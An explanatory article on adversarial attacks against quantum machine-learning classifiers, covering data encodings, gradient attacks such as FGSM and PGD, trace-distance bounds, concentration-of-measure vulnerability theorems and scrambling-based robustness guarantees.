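# Quantum-native adversarial attacks on quantum classifiers, and how they compare with classical perturbation attacks

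## How a quantum classifier reads data, and where an attacker can interfere

A quantum classifier is a machine-learning model that uses a quantum computer to label data. It encodes an input in a quantum state, transforms the state with a trained circuit, and derives a label from repeated measurements. Researchers have built quantum classifiers for data such as handwritten digits, medical images, radio signals and Android malware. They have mostly run them on simulators, and sometimes on quantum processors.

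Like other machine-learning models, quantum classifiers make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, Lu, Duan and Deng (2020) demonstrated this in simulations on both images and data from quantum physics. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Some expect quantum models to be easier to fool than classical ones, some expect them to be harder to fool, and others consider altered inputs less dangerous than tampering with the encoder, the circuit or the machine. All of these positions depend on how data enter a quantum computer and how answers come out of it.

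### Qubits, measurements and shots

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit has the same two basic states, but its general state is a pair of complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each basic state. Under the Born rule, measuring the qubit gives each outcome with probability equal to the squared absolute value of its amplitude. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, uses the example of a qubit with amplitudes (1+2i)/3 and −2/3, which gives 0 with probability 5/9 and 1 with probability 4/9. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the amplitudes form a vector of length one. A register of n qubits has an amplitude for every string of n zeros and ones, or 2ⁿ in all, so ten qubits have 1,024.

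Gates change the amplitudes. A gate is a unitary matrix, a reversible linear operation that preserves the length of every vector. A qubit with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2 gives 0 and 1 equally often when measured directly, and so does a qubit with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. But if a Hadamard gate (a common one-qubit operation) is applied before the measurement, the first state always gives 0 and the second always gives 1. A change to a state can therefore have no effect on the results of one measurement and completely change the results of another, depending on the gates applied before the measurement.

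Measurement also destroys most of what the state contained. Once a qubit has given the result 0, its state has collapsed to 0, and measuring it again gives 0 again. *Automata and Quantum Computing* (2015) states this rule for quantum systems in general. The user cannot copy the state before measuring it, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state. To learn more about the state, the user must prepare it, run the circuit and measure again, and each such run is called a shot.

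A quantum classifier's score has to be estimated from repeated measurements, called shots. The score is typically the probability that a certain measurement gives 1, and each shot gives a single 0 or 1. *Measurement-Budget Allocation in Quantum Learning with Finite-Shot Generalization Guarantees* (Catak, 2026) reports that estimating the score to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/(4ε²) shots, which is 25 shots for an accuracy of 0.1 and 2,500 for 0.01. A classical network computes its score to full numerical precision in one pass.

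How accurate the estimate must be depends on the margin, the gap between the score and the threshold at which the label changes. Casas, Bonet-Monroig and Pérez-Salinas (2024), in *The role of data-induced randomness in quantum machine learning classification tasks*, derived a sufficient condition from a standard probability bound. With M shots, the classifier gives the correct label with probability at least 1 − δ if the true score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least √(ln(2/δ)/(2M)). A margin of about 0.14 is enough for 95% reliability with 100 shots, and about 0.04 is enough with 1,000. Inputs nearer to the threshold may receive different labels on repeated runs, even without an attacker.

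### Getting data into the qubits

Most quantum classifiers start from classical data, such as the pixels of an image, and must turn them into a quantum state. The method used determines the number of qubits and the effect of a small change in the data.

Amplitude encoding uses the fewest qubits. It scales the list of N numbers to length one and uses the results as the amplitudes of a state of log₂N qubits, so a 256-pixel image fits into eight qubits. If N is not a power of two, zeros fill the remaining places. Using fewer qubits requires more gates. Lu and colleagues note that the circuit that prepares such a state generally has a depth proportional to the number of features, although approximations or structure in the data can reduce this considerably.

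Angle encoding stores each number as the rotation angle of its own qubit. In the version that Lu and colleagues describe, the user rescales each feature x to lie between 0 and π/2 and prepares a qubit with amplitudes cos x and sin x. This needs only one simple gate per qubit, but the 256-pixel image now takes 256 qubits. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of critical survey), Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested both encodings on a nine-qubit model. They had to compress each input to nine features for angle encoding, whereas amplitude encoding had room for 512. Any difference in robustness between the encodings in such a test may therefore come partly from the data lost in compression.

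The third method, re-uploading, enters the same data several times, with trained gates in between. *Data re-uploading for a universal quantum classifier* (Pérez-Salinas, Cervera-Lierta and colleagues, 2019) motivates it by a comparison with neural networks, in which every neuron of the first hidden layer receives the input. A quantum circuit cannot copy its state to do the same, but its user can enter the original data again. In this design, each layer rotates a qubit by angles of the form θ + w·x, where x is a feature and θ and w are trained numbers. One rotation takes up to three features, so longer inputs need several rotations per layer. In principle, a single qubit can approximate any continuous function if the circuit repeats the upload often enough. Re-uploading therefore uses fewer qubits but a deeper circuit, and a change to one pixel enters the computation several times.

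*Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning* (Wendlinger and Tscharke, 2024), a tutorial for the open-source quantum programming package PennyLane, contains a model small enough to follow from start to finish. It classifies greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels that show a plus, a minus or one of two T-shapes lying on their sides. The program lists the 256 pixel values three times over, which gives one number for each of the circuit's 768 rotation angles. The circuit has 32 layers of eight qubits, with three angles per qubit. Each angle is a pixel value multiplied by a trained weight, plus a trained constant. Every layer also contains gates that entangle the qubits, so that the state of one can no longer be described separately from the others.

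At the end, the program takes a reading from each of the first four qubits. Each reading is the average result over many hypothetical measurements, counting an outcome of 0 as +1 and an outcome of 1 as −1. The tutorial's simulator calculates these averages exactly, whereas a quantum processor would estimate them from shots. The largest of the four readings determines the symbol. After four passes through 200 training images, the model labelled 98% of 50 test images correctly.

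### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

The standard attacks on such a model come from classical machine learning. They use the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a model with parameters θ predicts poorly on an input x whose true label is y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and searches for a perturbation δ to the input that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

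Without a limit on δ, the task would be trivial because the attacker could replace the whole image. The usual limit is ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. With p = 2, this is the ordinary length of the perturbation. Image experiments most commonly use p = ∞, where the norm is the largest change to any pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the perturbation in one step:

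x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only this direction and moves every pixel by the full ε. In the best-known example, an ε of 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, made a leading image classifier of the time mislabel a picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such tiny changes suffice because a model has many inputs. If a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds the results, an attacker who shifts each input by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by ε·m·n. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the sum shifts by 1, although no single input changes noticeably. This argument does not apply unchanged to quantum classifiers. Gates act linearly on amplitudes, but the vector of amplitudes has a fixed length, and the final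 probabilities are the squared magnitudes of the amplitudes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and returns to the permitted region whenever it strays outside:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here Π is the projection onto the set of inputs within ε of the original. For the p = ∞ limit, Π clips each pixel's total change to between −ε and ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD has been the default test of robustness since. They tested classical image networks, however, so their results do not show that a quantum circuit's loss behaves as regularly.

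Wendlinger and Tscharke applied PGD to their classifier of plus and minus signs, with ten steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.1 per pixel. Accuracy on the attacked training images fell to about 0.1. Random guessing among four classes would give 0.25, so the attack pushed most images into a wrong class rather than just making the predictions random. The symbols remained easy for a person to recognise. The simulator supplied exact gradients for this attack, but on real hardware an attacker would have to estimate them from shots. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026) examines the resources this requires.

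### How far an attack moves the state

A limit on pixel changes says little about what happens to the quantum state. For this, researchers use the trace distance, which runs from 0 for identical states to 1 for states that some measurement can tell apart with certainty. By the definition in *Insights from Quantum Information into Fundamental Physics* (2017), it equals the largest difference in probability that any measurement can produce between two states. For pure states, which a single vector of amplitudes describes completely, *The state hidden subgroup problem and an efficient algorithm for locating unentanglement* (2024) gives the formula

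T = √(1 − |⟨ψ|φ⟩|²)

where |⟨ψ|φ⟩|² is the squared overlap of the two states. When the amplitudes are real numbers, the overlap is found by multiplying them pairwise and adding up the products.

Amplitude encoding can store the input (0.6, 0.8) in one qubit without rescaling, because the input already has length one. An attacker who raises the smaller entry by 0.1 and lowers the larger by 0.1 gets (0.7, 0.7), which normalises to about (0.707, 0.707). The overlap with the original state is (0.6 + 0.8) × 0.707, or about 0.99, and its square is 0.98. The trace distance, which is the most that any measurement outcome's probability can change, is therefore √0.02, or about 0.14. A plain measurement comes very close to this maximum, with the probability of outcome 1 falling from 0.64 to 0.50. If the classifier uses this probability as its score and assigns the label "1" to scores above 0.55, the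 attack changes the label.

If the attacker instead adds 0.1 to both entries, the perturbation is the same size under the p = ∞ limit, but (0.7, 0.9) points in almost the same direction as (0.6, 0.8), so the trace distance is only about 0.018. Doubling the original input to (1.2, 1.6) has no effect, because normalisation undoes it. An attacker therefore gains nothing by brightening every pixel of an image by the same factor, however large.

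In angle encoding, by contrast, the amplitudes are cos x and sin x, and a shift of 0.1 in the angle moves one qubit by a trace distance of sin 0.1, about 0.10, whatever the value of x. Shifts on separate qubits accumulate. If every qubit shifts by 0.1, the trace distance for the whole register is about 0.29 with nine qubits and about 0.96 with 256. Small changes also add up in a classical network, but trace distance refers to the best conceivable measurement, and a classifier that measures only one qubit, or four, may pick up only a fraction of it.

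Trace distance therefore limits the damage an attack can do. If the score is a probability and its margin exceeds the trace distance between the original and altered states, the label cannot change. Gates applied after the encoding do not alter this distance, and noise can only reduce it. In a circuit with re-uploading, however, the later gates also depend on the input, so an original image and its altered version pass through different circuits, and their states can move further apart with each upload.

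### Places of attack and the access they require

So far the attacker has changed only the input. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026), which has the same title as the paper by Lu and colleagues, divides the targets into input, circuit, measurement and hardware. Separating training data and encoded states from the input is also useful, because an attacker needs a different kind of access to change each.

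| Place | What the attacker changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labels or examples, before training | A way to contribute data; some methods also need the encoding circuit |
| Input | Pixels or other features, before encoding | Control of the input, plus gradients, answers to queries or a substitute model |
| State | The quantum state, after encoding | Control of the encoder's output, or of the source when the data are quantum from the start |
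| Circuit | Gates or trained angles | The stored model, the compiler or an insider's position |
| Readout | Measurement results, or their conversion into a label | Influence over the readout hardware or the software that processes its results |
| Machine | The physical conditions under which the circuit runs | Jobs on the same processor, its control system or the device itself |

What the attacker knows about the model matters as much as where they attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the circuit, its trained parameters and the loss function, and can compute gradients directly. The basic forms of FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. One option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds a substitute model, runs PGD on it and hopes the resulting examples also fool the target. In a grey-box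 attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. Razavi-Far and colleagues give the example of an insider at a cloud provider who knows how a customer encodes data but not the design of the trained circuit.

White-box access is a strong assumption for a model that runs on someone else's machine, and results obtained under it mainly show how bad an attack could become. They are still useful to a defender, who cannot count on the model staying secret forever. State-level attacks also assume strong access. Someone who sends an image to a cloud service has no obvious way to alter the state after encoding, but someone who controls a quantum sensor or communication link that feeds the classifier might be able to.

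An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns a particular wrong label, such as 9 for a handwritten 7. Targeted attacks are usually harder, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

### What counts as "quantum-native"

Researchers disagree about which of these attacks are distinctively quantum. In their survey, Razavi-Far and colleagues sometimes use "quantum-native" narrowly, for noise applied directly to the encoded state within a limit on trace distance, and sometimes for attacks that arise from the larger attack surface of quantum systems in general. Nowmi and colleagues classify attacks by mechanism. They class FGSM and PGD as classical-style even when the target is a quantum model, but call a label-poisoning method "quantum-specific" because it chooses the false labels by comparing encoded states.

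*Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "QML-specific" (for quantum machine learning) more loosely, applying it to uniform random noise on the encoder's rotation angles. In its experiments this attack almost never succeeded, while PGD was the most effective method tested. Goodfellow and colleagues had already explained that random noise makes a poor attack on classical models because its effects in different directions tend to cancel, so this result doesn't show that attacks on quantum states are weak. A fair test would compare PGD with a perturbation of the state that was optimised just as carefully.

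Here, a quantum-native attack is one that relies on the encoding, the circuit's structure or the measurement. The definition depends on the method, not the target, so ordinary FGSM on an image's pixels is still a classical attack even if the image goes to a quantum classifier. PGD qualifies if it keeps perturbations within a given trace distance, because it then uses the geometry of the encoding. Hidden gates in the circuit and poisoned labels chosen using the encoder also qualify. Interference from a neighbouring program on a shared processor qualifies if it works by disturbing the victim's gates or readout, but stealing the password to a quantum cloud account does not qualify.

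## The case that quantum state space makes classifiers easier to fool

Each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes in a quantum state, so twenty qubits have more than a million. This growth is much of the appeal of quantum machine learning, but *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations* (Liu and Wittek, 2019) argues that it is also a security problem. The paper proves that if inputs cover the space of quantum states evenly, the change needed to cause an error shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. The result holds for every circuit and training method.

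### Adversarial risk

The risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a randomly chosen input. Liu and Wittek write this as μ(M), where M is the set of mislabelled states and μ is the probability distribution of the inputs. The adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly chosen input lies within distance ε of some state in M. A classifier with a risk of 1% can have an adversarial risk of 99% if almost all inputs lie within ε of a mislabelled state.

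This definition requires a true label for every possible state, including states that represent nothing. In *Robust in Practice*, Liao, Convy and colleagues (2020) therefore preferred to count any nearby change of label, whether or not the new label is wrong. For evenly distributed states, they found the same kind of exponential vulnerability under both definitions.

### Concentration of measure

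The proof relies on a property of many high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. If a region fills a fixed share of such a space, almost every other point lies close to it. On an ordinary globe, the band that extends a tenth of a radius above and below the plane of the equator contains 10% of the surface, but on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same band contains about 99.8%.

The reason is that the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With d coordinates, the squares average 1/d, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so most points in one hemisphere are about 1/√d away from the other. Any other region that fills half the sphere is at least as easy to reach, because a hemisphere gains the least area when its border moves outward by a fixed distance.

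An n-qubit state has d = 2ⁿ amplitudes, and their squared sizes also add up to 1. The distance 1/√d is about 0.031 for 10 qubits and 0.001 for 20, and it halves with every two additional qubits.

Suppose a classifier's score is the probability that measuring one qubit gives 1, and the label changes at 0.5. For random input states, the score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√(d+1)) around 0.5, where d is the dimension of the state space. This is 0.016 for 10 qubits and 0.0005 for 20. Almost every such input is then so close to the threshold that a small perturbation changes its label.

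### The theorem of Liu and Wittek

A good classifier errs on far less than half of its inputs, so the proof must also cover small error sets. Liu and Wittek adapted a classical machine learning method from *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018). They treat each input as the result of applying a unitary matrix to a fixed starting state. The matrix is Haar-random, which is the equivalent of choosing a point on a sphere without favouring any direction. The distance ε between two matrices is the Hilbert–Schmidt distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. The trace distance between the two resulting states is at most ε.

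In this space, the points within ε of any region that fills at least half of it make up everything except a share of at most √2·exp(−ε²d/4). The proof uses this fact twice:

1. Choose a distance ε₁ at which this leftover share is smaller than μ(M). The states within ε₁ of an error must then fill more than half the space. Otherwise the remaining states would fill at least half, and some of them would have to lie within ε₁ of M, which contradicts the way they were chosen.
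2. Expand this larger region by a further distance ε₂. Since it already fills more than half the space, the expansion covers almost everything.

Liu and Wittek conclude that an adversarial risk below R is possible only if

ε² < (4/d) · ln( 2 / (μ(M)(1 − R)) )

Liao and colleagues add the two distances before squaring, which is strictly the correct order. This correction raises the limit on ε by at most about 41% and does not change how the limit depends on d. With it, if a classifier mislabels 5% of random states, at least half of all states lie within 0.18 of an error for 10 qubits and within 0.006 for 20 qubits.

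Higher accuracy offers little protection because the error rate appears only inside a logarithm. Cutting the error rate a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, raises the 10-qubit figure only from 0.18 to 0.24.

Two later papers, *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023) and *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* (2024), overstate the result by giving the size of the perturbation as 2⁻ⁿ, which is how ε² scales, not ε. For 10 qubits, this would be 0.001 instead of 0.031. A perturbation that small couldn't move the typical score of the one-qubit classifier above across the threshold, which is 0.016 away, because changing a state can't shift a probability by more than the trace distance.

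### The cost of checking for tampering

The theorem also has consequences for users who outsource the preparation of quantum states. Liu and Wittek consider a user who knows which state she wants but must ask a possibly hostile supplier to prepare it. She can test some of the copies, but if tiny changes are enough to cause errors, her test must be extremely precise. They calculate that she needs at least on the order of d⁴ copies, or about a trillion for 10 qubits. Needing that many copies would cancel the exponential speed-up that many proposed quantum algorithms promise.

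However, the exponent is too high. When the proof converts distances between matrices into overlaps between states, it assumes that Alice's starting state is the one on which the two matrices agree most closely, which need not be true. The valid conversion allows the overlap to differ from 1 by order 1/d, not 1/d². The same testing method then needs on the order of d² copies, or about a million for 10 qubits. This number still grows exponentially with the number of qubits, so the conflict between security and speed remains.

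### Several classifiers at once

A defender might hope to catch an attack by comparing the answers of several different models. Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, extended the theorem to a set of k classifiers. Let μ_min be the lowest error rate in the set. They proved that at least a share R₀ of inputs is vulnerable in all k classifiers if

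ε² ≥ (4/d) · ln( 2k / (μ_min(1 − R₀)) )

In the proof, each of the k classifiers is safe on at most a fraction (1 − R₀)/k of inputs, so these safe inputs make up at most 1 − R₀ of all inputs, even if none of them overlap. Adding classifiers is therefore a weak defence, since k adds only (4/d)·ln k to ε². For 10 qubits, error rates of 5% and R₀ = 1/2, the distance rises from 0.18 for one classifier to 0.29 for a thousand, after the same correction as before.

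Gong and Deng define the vulnerable inputs as those within ε of an error of each classifier, but these errors can be different states. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a single altered input fools all k models, although it is usually described that way. If two classifiers never err on the same state, no input can fool both, yet the inequality still applies to them.

Gong and Deng's simulations provide direct evidence of shared errors. They trained eight quantum classifiers on 256-pixel images of handwritten digits, stored in eight qubits by amplitude encoding, and found altered images of a 1 and a 9 that fooled all eight. The altered and original states had a fidelity (a measure of overlap) of about 96%. Depending on the definition of fidelity, this corresponds to a trace distance of 0.20 or 0.28, three to five times 1/√d, which is 0.0625 here. Gong and Deng say larger changes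 were needed because the number of dimensions was small.

They also proved a limit on universal perturbations, where the attacker applies one fixed change to every input. If the inputs cover state space evenly, a fixed unitary operation moves as many states out of the set of misclassified states as into it, so the average error rate stays the same. A fixed operation can still increase errors on a particular collection of inputs, and search algorithms can find operations that do.

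### Attackers who can reach only single qubits

The attacker in these proofs can apply any operation to the whole register, including ones that entangle all the qubits. Gong, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings*, considered a weaker attacker who can only rotate individual qubits. Their inputs are unentangled states with each qubit chosen independently at random, and they measure an attack by the fraction τ of qubits it alters. They proved that altering a fraction τ of order 1/√n is enough to make a fixed share of inputs vulnerable.

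With two equally common classes, their formula gives τ = √(ln 32 / n) for an adversarial risk of one half. The attacker must alter about 6 of 10 qubits, 19 of 100, or 59 of 1,000. This fraction falls slowly, and the result gives little cause for concern about the small circuits used in most experiments. The attacker may also rotate each chosen qubit by any amount, and a large enough rotation of one qubit can produce a trace distance of 1. An attack that alters few qubits may therefore be very large by the measure that Liu and Wittek's theorem limits.

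### Whether real inputs fill state space

All of these theorems assume random inputs, which is hard to defend for real data. In angle encoding, ten features set ten angles, whereas a general ten-qubit state has 2,046 free parameters. A Haar-random state therefore has zero probability of being one that the encoding can produce.

Liao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of the digits 0 and 1. If its designer adds a third class for all states that do not encode a digit, this class fills the entire space and the theorem gives no limit. If the designer instead divides the whole space between 0 and 1, the theorem applies only to random states, which are almost never images.

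Amplitude encoding can produce many more states, but images still occupy a small part of state space because pixel values are never negative. Two 256-pixel images of pure noise, with independent values between 0 and 1, have a squared overlap of about 0.56, compared with an average of 1/256 for two random states of eight qubits. Data that are quantum from the start can be even more restricted. Gong and Deng also classified the lowest-energy states of a chain of magnetic spins, which depended on a single number, the strength of a magnetic field. They acknowledged that legitimate inputs may occupy only a tiny part of state space, and that this could make a defence possible. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* (2025) assumes random inputs in one of its theorems but describes this as a simplification that may make the results too pessimistic.

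If the assumption were true, quantum classifiers would be of little use even without an attacker. When scores typically differ from the threshold by 0.0005, as in the 20-qubit example, reading a label takes on the order of a million shots. A classifier that works with a few thousand shots must therefore have inputs with much larger margins than random states.

### The reply of Liao and colleagues

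Liao and colleagues replaced random states with a model of realistic data. In this model, a smooth generator turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into an image, as image-generating neural networks do. Angle encoding then maps each pixel to a qubit. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi had used the same kind of model for classical data in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018).

The initial random numbers do show concentration of measure. If no class contains more than half of the data, at least half of the inputs lie within a distance of about 1.4 of a different class, however many random numbers there are. Liao and colleagues assume that the total change in pixel values from a step of this size stays bounded as images grow. If a total change of 1 is spread evenly over all pixels, the trace distance between the original and changed quantum states falls as 1/√n, where n is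 the number of qubits, from about 0.47 with 10 qubits to 0.10 with 256. For random states of 256 qubits, by comparison, 1/√d is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, where d is the dimension of the state space.

This removes the proof of exponential vulnerability for such data but does not prove the classifiers robust. The result is an upper limit on the perturbation a classifier can withstand, and Liao and colleagues note that actual robustness is probably lower. They cite classical networks whose robustness was one or two orders of magnitude below comparable limits. Their analysis leaves out amplitude encoding.

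An attacker who can alter the state directly may also produce one that doesn't encode any image, for example by entangling the qubits. As a defence, Liao and colleagues propose measuring each qubit separately, finding the image whose encoding best fits the results and classifying that instead. This guarantees only a little robustness. If a 20-qubit classifier withstands changes of up to 0.1 in trace distance when the altered state still encodes an image, the defence guarantees that it withstands arbitrary changes only up to about 0.0001.

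### What is quantum and what is only dimension

Liu and Wittek's argument uses little quantum mechanics beyond the choice of space. Mahloujifar and colleagues had already proved the general version for any space with concentration of measure. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that, for data on high-dimensional spheres, a model's error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance from a data point to the nearest error. The neural networks they trained came close to this limit. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) contains similar theorems for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, provided the data are not too concentrated in small regions.

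The three quantum results have close classical counterparts. In the table, n is the number of qubits and N the number of classical features.

| Assumption about inputs | Quantum result | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly distributed | Liu and Wittek: a change of order 1/√(2ⁿ) suffices | Gilmer and colleagues: a change of order 1/√N suffices on a sphere |
| Made of independent random parts | Gong and colleagues: altering about √n of n qubits suffices | Mahloujifar and colleagues: altering about √N of N features suffices |
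| Produced by a smooth generator | Liao and colleagues: the limit on robustness falls as 1/√n | Fawzi and colleagues: the limit depends on the generator's smoothness |

Only the first row contains an exponential, and for classical data its meaning depends on the encoding. Amplitude encoding stores N pixels in N amplitudes, so d = N, and 1/√d is 0.0625 for a 256-pixel image whether the numbers are the amplitudes of eight qubits or a normalised list in an ordinary computer. The vulnerability appears exponential only when measured against the number of qubits, which is the logarithm of the number of pixels. With angle encoding, the state space grows exponentially faster than the data, but the data remain on a thin surface within it. The exponential result is therefore most relevant to data that are quantum from the start and close to random.

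A classifier can still be vulnerable when the assumption is false, as recent work on classical networks illustrates. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at different resolutions. As the resolution rose, adversarial examples became easier to construct, even though each class of images occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, contrary to what most of the classical theorems assume. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, offer a possible explanation. When data form a thin surface in a large space, many directions lead off it, and a model can classify points on the surface well while misclassifying points just beside it. Quantum classifiers could have the same weakness, especially against attacks on the quantum state itself.

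Even where a nearby error exists, an attacker has to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that efficient algorithms can find such errors for classical inputs made of independent parts, but the theorems about quantum states prove only that the errors exist. Gong and colleagues also describe a defence that scrambles each state with a secret random operation before the attacker can reach it. For typical gates, the attacker's gradients then have a variance of order 1/d, so the number of shots needed to measure them grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

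## The case that encoding and circuit limits protect quantum classifiers

The attacker in the theorems on exponential vulnerability can produce any quantum state, but someone who changes only an image's pixels can reach only the states that the encoder allows. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, Dowling, West and colleagues start from this restriction and argue that quantum classifiers have built-in protection. They prove guarantees against three kinds of attack:

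- weak attacks, which change the features slightly and are tailored to one input
- strong local attacks, which change a few features by any amount, provided that the circuit does little "scrambling" of information
- universal attacks, which make the same change to every input, provided that the circuit is sufficiently "chaotic"

Dowling and colleagues offer these results as an explanation for experiments in which quantum models resisted attacks made on classical networks. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) also reports this resistance.

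### Weak attacks

The guarantee against weak attacks comes from a limit on all measurements. If T is the trace distance between the encoded states of the original and altered inputs, the probability of any measurement outcome differs by at most T between them. Running the trained circuit and then measuring a qubit is one way to measure the encoded state, so this limit applies whatever the circuit.

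Many classifiers use as their score the average E of a measurement with outcomes +1 and −1. If p is the probability of +1, then E = 2p − 1. A change of at most T in p therefore changes E by at most twice as much:

|E′ − E| ≤ 2T

If the label changes at E = 0, an input with a score of 0.5 keeps its label under any attack that moves its quantum state by a trace distance of less than 0.25.

The encoding determines how large the trace distance T can become. In angle encoding with amplitudes cos x and sin x, an attacker who shifts each of n features by at most ε can raise T to at most √(1 − cos²ⁿ ε), which is roughly √n · ε for small changes. In amplitude encoding, T is at most ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂, the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the original vector of pixel values. Dowling and colleagues count amplitude encoding as protected against weak attacks, but their argument scales the perturbation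 to the length of the image vector. Experiments more often use a fixed limit per pixel, which gives dark images less protection than bright ones.

Re-uploading weakens the guarantee because a defender has to add the limits for the separate uploads. Trained weights that multiply the features can also increase how far the quantum state moves.

### Strong attacks on a few features

A sticker on a traffic sign changes few pixels but may change them completely. In angle encoding, flipping just one qubit from 0 to 1 produces a trace distance of 1, so the limit of 2T gives no protection. The effect on the label then depends on how strongly the circuit connects the attacked qubits to the measured one.

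If the qubits form a line and each layer of gates connects only neighbours, a qubit's influence spreads by at most one position per layer in each direction. A measurement of one qubit after five layers therefore depends on at most 11 qubits, and in a 100-qubit circuit, changes to the other 89 don't affect it. Deeper circuits can spread information from one qubit across the whole register until no measurement of a few qubits can recover it, which physicists call scrambling.

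The usual measure of scrambling is the out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC). Applied to an attack, it is

C = tr(M V† M V)/d

Here V is the attacker's operation, V† is its inverse, and M is the final measurement translated back through the circuit into a measurement of the input state. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and d = 2ⁿ. The name refers to the order of the operators, which alternate between earlier and later points in the computation. C is 1 if the attack changes no input's score and −1 if it reverses the sign of every score. For a single qubit measured directly, shifting the encoded angle by θ gives C = cos 2θ.

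For Haar-random input states, C is also the correlation between the scores before and after the attack. In a large register, the attack then changes about arccos(C)/π of the labels, which is 4.5% for C = 0.99, 14% for C = 0.9 and 50% for C = 0. A circuit with little scrambling resists most local attacks because it keeps C close to 1.

The drawback of this protection is that a circuit that cannot respond to a feature also cannot use it for classification. The protection also helps little against an attacker who knows which features matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, trained 20-qubit classifiers and measured how strongly each input affected the loss. On quantum data, the large effects came from eight neighbouring qubits near the middle of the line. On handwritten letters, 15%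 of the pixels accounted for about 90% of the total gradient. Zhang and colleagues attacked only those pixels, which reduced the computation needed for the attack.

*Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* extends this work to classifiers split into several parts and allows perturbations at more than one point. Its bound on the likely change in the output grows with the sum of the perturbations' distances from the identity, the operation that changes nothing. Like Dowling and colleagues, it assumes Haar-random inputs, which makes guarantees about the absolute size of a change almost uninformative. For 10 qubits, the score E of a random state is typically about 0.03 from zero, and even an attack with C = 0 typically shifts it by only about 0.04, which is enough to change half the labels.

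### Universal attacks

In angle encoding, adding the same pattern to every image applies the same rotations to every encoded state, because rotations about one axis add up. A perfect universal attack on a two-class model would reverse every score, which requires C = −1. Such an attack can be easy in a circuit with little scrambling. If one qubit passes almost unchanged to the readout, the attacker only has to flip that qubit.

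In a chaotic circuit, a local change spreads through the whole register in a complicated way and affects the score differently from input to input. Chaos is a stronger condition than scrambling, because circuits built only from Clifford gates, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently, can also spread a one-qubit operation across many qubits, but in a simple and regular pattern. Dowling and colleagues express the condition for protection against universal attacks as an OTOC far below 1.

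A value of C near zero stops the attacker from reversing labels consistently, but with evenly distributed states half the labels still change, so a two-class model performs no better than guessing. Even a small shift can change many labels. In a random circuit, shifting every qubit's angle by δ gives C ≈ cos²ⁿ δ on average, so with 100 qubits and a shift of 0.1, C is about 0.37 and roughly 38% of labels change. Gong and Deng's result that a fixed operation leaves the average error rate unchanged is consistent with this because they compare each altered state with its own true label, not the original input's label.

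The guarantees against local and universal attacks therefore favour different circuits. Protection against changes to a few features requires C near 1, while protection against consistent label reversal is strongest in circuits that bring C close to 0. Applied to the two main encodings, with the input encoded once, the arguments give these conditions:

| Attack | Amplitude encoding | Angle encoding |
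|---|---|---|
| Weak, tailored to one input | Protected if the perturbation is short enough relative to the image's length | Protected if the shifts on all qubits together move the state by less than the margin |
| Strong, on a few features | Protected if the changed pixels contribute little to the image's length | Protected if the circuit scrambles little (C near 1) |
| Universal | The argument does not carry over, because the same pixel change acts differently on each image | Protected against consistent label reversal if the circuit is chaotic (C near 0) |

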